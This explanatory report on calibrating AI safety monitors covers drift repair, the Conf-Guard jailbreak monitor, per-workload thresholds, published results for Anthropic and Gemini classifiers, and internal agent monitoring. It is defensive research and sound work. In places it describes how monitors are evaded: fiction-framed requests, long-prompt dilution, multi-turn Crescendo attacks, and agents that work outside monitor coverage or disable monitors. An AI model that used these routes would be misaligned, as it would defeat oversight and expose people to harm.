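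After an alarm, the repair procedure labels a batch of 300 current items, retrains the monitor and checks it on another 300 labelled items. If the result isn't good enough, it labels up to three more batches. This met the required standard in 79 of 100 cases and used a median of 600 labels per case. The retrained monitor caught a larger share of violations in only 44 of the 79, which suggests that many of the alarms did not reflect a serious loss of performance.

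Sandoval and Topcu then introduced one category of harm after another. After each successful repair, they added the latest category to the reference traffic at the rate it had reached when the alarm went off. In the longest sequence, 54.4% of the reference traffic was attack material after four repairs, and a fifth campaign, of fraud prompts, raised no alarm. In another sequence, the monitor missed a campaign from the "material harm" category when 42.5% of the reference traffic was attack material. The monitor had caught both categories in all ten runs when each arrived alone after a clean baseline.

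Including the earlier attacks in these references probably raised the number of doubtful verdicts that counted as normal. The references were not simply mislabelled, because the retrained monitor had learned from labelled examples of those attacks. A missed campaign also triggers no labelling, so an operator would have no new labels to reveal the failure.

### Calibrating on attacks instead

A monitor can avoid depending on harmless calibration data by setting its threshold on attacks. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) does this for conversations in which a user works towards a jailbreak over several turns. (It is unrelated to ConfGuard, the industrial maintenance monitor.) Conf-Guard scores the conversation after each turn and stops it if the score crosses a threshold. It is calibrated on malicious conversations, labelled with the turn at which each jailbreak succeeds, and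 uses the least strict threshold that stops enough of them in time.

If future malicious conversations are exchangeable with these, Conf-Guard stops at least the chosen share of them before the user sees a harmful response. The guarantee limits missed attacks but not false alarms. A change in harmless conversations therefore cannot invalidate the guarantee, but it could make the monitor stop far more harmless conversations.

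The minimum sizes are the same as for harmless calibration data. Five malicious conversations can support a guarantee of at most 5/6, or 83%, and a 95% guarantee requires 19. Below the minimum, Conf-Guard meets its guarantee by stopping every conversation at the start. Zhang and colleagues tried calibration sets of 5 to 100 conversations and found that 60 gave results close to those from the full set of 416. Results from small sets can still fall well below the target by chance. With 30 independent conversations and a 90% target, one calibration set in twenty would produce a monitor that stops fewer than about 80% of attacks.

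The number of false alarms depends on how well the scores separate attacks from harmless conversations. On a dataset of human-written jailbreaks and real WildChat conversations, the best version of Conf-Guard let 47.2% of attacks succeed when it stopped 5% of harmless conversations. The best existing classifier let 56.2% succeed at the same rate. Reducing successful attacks to 23.6% meant stopping 12.4% of harmless conversations.

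Zhang and colleagues also calibrated Conf-Guard on ten attack strategies and tested it on three others, including Crescendo, which leads the model gradually towards a harmful request. The guarantee still held in most cases, but one failure came when the scores relied on the classifier LlamaPromptGuard-2. Because this method calibrates on attacks, changes in ordinary users' habits don't affect the guarantee, but attackers can break it by changing their strategies, which they have a reason to do.

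### Fresh labels, separate thresholds and abstention

Labels on current traffic address the problem most directly, because they show whether a change is harmless. A few hundred randomly chosen harmless cases from current traffic may be enough to certify a 1% false-alarm limit.

Labelling randomly chosen cases is much less useful for finding rare attacks. In Sandoval and Topcu's experiments, the new category made up about a tenth of traffic when the alarm went off, so a batch of 300 labels would contain around 35 examples. If the category made up 0.1% of traffic, the batch would have a 74% chance of containing none. Labelling the highest-scoring cases, as Label-Trim does, is a better way to keep attacks out of a refreshed calibration set, but it misses attacks with low scores.

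The labels also have to be accurate. Sandoval and Topcu used a language model as the judge, and its labels matched human labels on 93% of items in the dataset they used for monitoring. If one item in 1,000 were harmful and the judge mislabelled 7% of harmless items, it would produce about 70 wrong "harmful" labels for every correct one. People would have to check the "harmful" labels before the operator could decide whether an attack was under way.

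Separate thresholds help when the mix of known workloads changes. Suppose a shared threshold flags 0.5% of harmless coding requests and 5.5% of harmless creative writing requests. If 90% of requests are for coding, the overall FPR is 1%. If the split becomes even, the FPR rises to 3%, although the requests within each workload haven't changed. If each workload has its own threshold, set to flag 1% of its harmless requests, the overall FPR stays at 1% whatever the mix.

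Separate thresholds require a calibration set for each workload. Ten workloads require 2,990 harmless cases for 95% confidence in each 1% limit, and a new workload starts with none. Attackers may also be able to choose which threshold applies to them. DeBERTa scored most creative prompts as unsafe, so a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms on creative writing would have to be very high. An attacker could then disguise a harmful request as fiction to have it judged by that threshold. Assigning thresholds by product or customer account would be harder to exploit than assigning them by the content of the prompt.

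Abstention means declining to score a case when there is too little comparable trusted data. Zhu and Chang divided their simulated system into 72 combinations of component and demand level. They scored a combination only if at least 14 of 15 clean partitions contained 12 or more relevant observations. This requirement ruled out 17 combinations, and a similar check on current data ruled out one more. None of the 20 remaining components produced a stable false detection, so the true rate of such detections is below 13.9% with 95% confidence.

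When a safety monitor abstains, the system must still either allow the request, block it or send it for further review. Allowing it gives attackers a reason to look for unfamiliar inputs, while blocking it penalises harmless users with unusual needs. Review by a person or a slower monitor avoids both problems if there are few enough cases, and a person's decisions can label a new calibration set. Review is easier when an agent's action can wait an hour than when a user expects a chatbot reply within seconds. Zhu and Chang also warn that abstentions may be concentrated in rare conditions, where failures could then go unexamined.

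## Reports from monitors in use

Developers can run a monitor on far more harmless traffic than any researcher can collect. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published papers about monitors built for live services. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described Anthropic's first classifiers against weapons misuse. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues presented the two-stage successor, and Kramár and colleagues published their work on Gemini probes in the same month. The table shows what the three papers disclose about trusted data.

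| | Constitutional Classifiers (2025) | Two-stage successor (2026) | Gemini probes (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless data used to set thresholds | WildChat and OR-Bench | WildChat | Short non-coding prompts |
| Number of harmless cases | Not published | Not published | 8,283 |
| Taken from the developer's own live traffic | No | No | Partly |
| Flag or refusal rate on live traffic | 0.38 points above the unguarded model | 0.05% | Not published |
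| Recalibration schedule | Not published | Not published | Not published |

### Anthropic's classifiers

The 2025 classifiers are language models trained on synthetic examples. Another model wrote these examples from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Anthropic added ordinary harmless text from outside contractors but none from its own users.

In the best-known robustness result from Sharma and colleagues, red-teamers attacked an early prototype for more than 3,000 hours without finding a jailbreak that drew detailed enough answers to all ten test questions. That prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. The paper's best-known refusal figure, a 0.38-point rise, comes from a later classifier that covered only chemical weapons, which the team tested with automated attacks. An improved classifier with the prototype's broader scope refused about 1.74%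 of traffic.

The team set the later classifier's thresholds by trying many combinations for its input and output classifiers and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits. Refusals could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations and by at most five points on OR-Bench, a benchmark for unnecessary refusals. The false positive rate on single-turn WildChat prompts could not exceed 5%.

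The 0.38-point increase was measured on 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals and has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.55 points. The effect also varies widely between users. The classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of chemistry questions from WildChat. They falsely flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A working chemist could therefore be blocked far more often than the live average suggests.

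Adding synthetic examples of specific permitted topics to a general pool of harmless data improved robustness by more than 40%. Sharma and colleagues suggest that these examples help the classifier recognise the harmless queries used to set the thresholds. If those queries score lower, the operator can lower the thresholds without causing more false alarms. "Harmless" here meant anything outside the chemical-weapons policy, so the permitted topics included phishing scams and fake IDs.

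In their 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems on live refusals and red-teaming. They counted a jailbreak as serious if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Model protected | Refusals on live traffic | Serious jailbreaks found | Red-team queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
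| One classifier for the whole exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two stages, without a probe | Claude Opus 4 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Two stages, with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The team set the first two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and the second stage of the third to flag 0.1% when used alone. The team does not explain how it set the final system's threshold. All three known thresholds produced fewer refusals on live traffic than on WildChat, possibly because WildChat contains more borderline or harmful requests than Claude's traffic. Researchers who moved thresholds between public datasets often found the opposite. Here, a threshold set on live traffic could have been lower and caught more attacks within the same 0.1% limit.

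The four refusal rates are hard to compare because the systems protected different models and ran at different times. The red-teaming counts are also small. If the final system were as vulnerable as the first, and the queries were independent, red-teamers would still have about a 12% chance of finding at most one serious jailbreak in 198,000 queries.

Red-teaming can reveal weaknesses that a refusal rate cannot. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. During the 2025 tests, a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Counting the classifier's alarms would not have exposed this error, because the classifier still flagged the answers.

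### Google DeepMind's probes

Kramár and colleagues studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google put into Gemini. Their harmless data came partly from user traffic with personal information removed. They deliberately used data from one Google product for training and from another for validation and testing. They also set thresholds on non-coding prompts and tested them on coding prompts, so the results include some of the mismatch a deployed probe would face.

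Long prompts caused the most striking failure. An attention probe computes a weighted average over a prompt's tokens, so a short harmful request can have little effect on the average when the prompt is very long. The selected probe instead averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

| Probe | Training prompts | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | False alarms on short harmless prompts |
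|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Short only | 87.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Attention | Short and long | 1.3% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Highest ten-token average | Short only | 3.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

An operator who tracked only false alarms would have preferred the first probe, even though it missed nearly nine in ten long attacks. Training on long examples fixed the problem, but a better design worked almost as well without them.

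Other shifts were harder to fix. The selected probe missed 8.6% of short attacks, 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. The training set included only 41 multi-turn attacks, which may partly explain the 26% miss rate. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, also missed more multi-turn attacks than short ones.

These rates depend heavily on how the operator weighs the two kinds of error. The researchers also tried counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic 50 times as heavily as a missed attack, instead of ten times. False alarms on short harmless prompts fell from 0.7% to 0.2%, but the probe missed 17% of short attacks and 70% of the rewritten ones. Google did not publish the deployed threshold in this paper, so readers cannot tell which results are closer to Gemini's actual performance.

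### What a live flag rate shows

A monitor's flag rate in live use gives an upper bound on its FPR without any labelled conversations. False alarms cannot outnumber all alarms, so if a monitor flags 0.05% of traffic and nearly all traffic is harmless, its FPR is at most about 0.05%. This bound applies to the real mix of users, languages and tasks, which no public dataset reproduces. With millions of exchanges, the sampling error is also tiny.

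The flag rate does not show how many alarms are correct. A rate of 0.05% means 500 alarms in a million exchanges. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, only 100 of the million are harmful, so at least 400 alarms are false. If harmful exchanges are more common, most alarms could be correct. Neither of Anthropic's papers reports what share of live refusals was justified.

A rate per exchange also doesn't show how many people are affected, which matters more when a developer can act against a whole account. OpenAI lists account-level enforcement alongside a conversation monitor in its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

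### Estimating missed harms

To learn what a monitor misses, someone has to check traffic it did not flag. None of the three papers reports checking a random sample of unflagged live traffic. Their detection rates come from red-teamers and prepared attacks, which may differ from what real attackers try.

Even a clean result from such a check would be limited. The reasoning is the same as for the minimum calibration sizes. If a share p of unflagged exchanges is harmful, n independent random checks find none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the largest p compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence is

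p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Suppose that a monitor flags 500 of a service's million exchanges, and reviewers read 3,000 of the rest and find nothing harmful. The upper bound on the harmful share of unflagged exchanges is then 3/3,000, or 0.1%, so the monitor could still have missed about 1,000. Even if all 500 alarms were correct, it might have caught only a third of the harmful exchanges.

The check is weaker still when harm is rare. If only 100 of the million exchanges were harmful and the monitor missed every one, there is about a 74% chance that 3,000 checks would find none of them. Showing that the monitor missed no more than ten per million would take about 300,000 checks that all found no missed harm, or 10,000 hours of reading at two minutes each.

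The bound also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful exchange. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. Even with perfect recognition, finding one harmful exchange instead of none raises the bound to about 4.7/n. Reading 3,000 messages from 100 conversations does not count as 3,000 independent checks.

Operators can make better use of reviewers by having them concentrate on suspicious traffic. In Cunningham and colleagues' final system, the probe escalated about 55,000 of every million exchanges, and the full system refused 500. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 of the 54,500 that were escalated but not refused and found nothing harmful. Operators could then estimate that this group contained at most about 55 missed harms. The review would give no such limit for the 945,000 exchanges that the probe never escalated, which would include any attack that fooled the probe.

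### Monitoring agents inside laboratories

AI developers also monitor the agents their own staff use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes classifiers that can block actions and automated monitoring that reviews internal use after it happens. An alarm raised afterwards does not interrupt anyone's work, so the operator can tolerate more false alarms, provided that the harm is reversible or slow enough to stop.

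With internal agents, some activity may never reach the monitor. If a monitor covers only 80% of agent activity and catches 90% of the misconduct there, it catches 72% overall, assuming misconduct is equally common in the other 20%. An agent that can choose to work outside the monitor's coverage, or switch the monitor off, could reduce this further. A larger calibration set would not help with gaps in coverage or with agents evading the monitor.

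*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise, begun in July 2026, in which outside researchers examined OpenAI's internal monitor. They focused on what fraction of agent activity OpenAI monitored and whether agents could disable or subvert the system. The researchers had access to OpenAI's code and the monitor's prompts, and interviewed about a dozen staff. They found several new vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page internal report. The exercise did not cover changes that OpenAI was already making.

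Published error rates for agent monitors can also leave out difficult cases. Alfano and colleagues trained and evaluated their cyber-misuse probe without the chunks that their AI judge left unlabelled. If those chunks are more ambiguous than the rest, the probe may make more mistakes in use than the paper reports. It is also not yet known whether the probe transfers to other deployed systems.

METR reviewed Anthropic's August report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report, so they assessed Anthropic's account of its monitoring and did not test the monitors. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.
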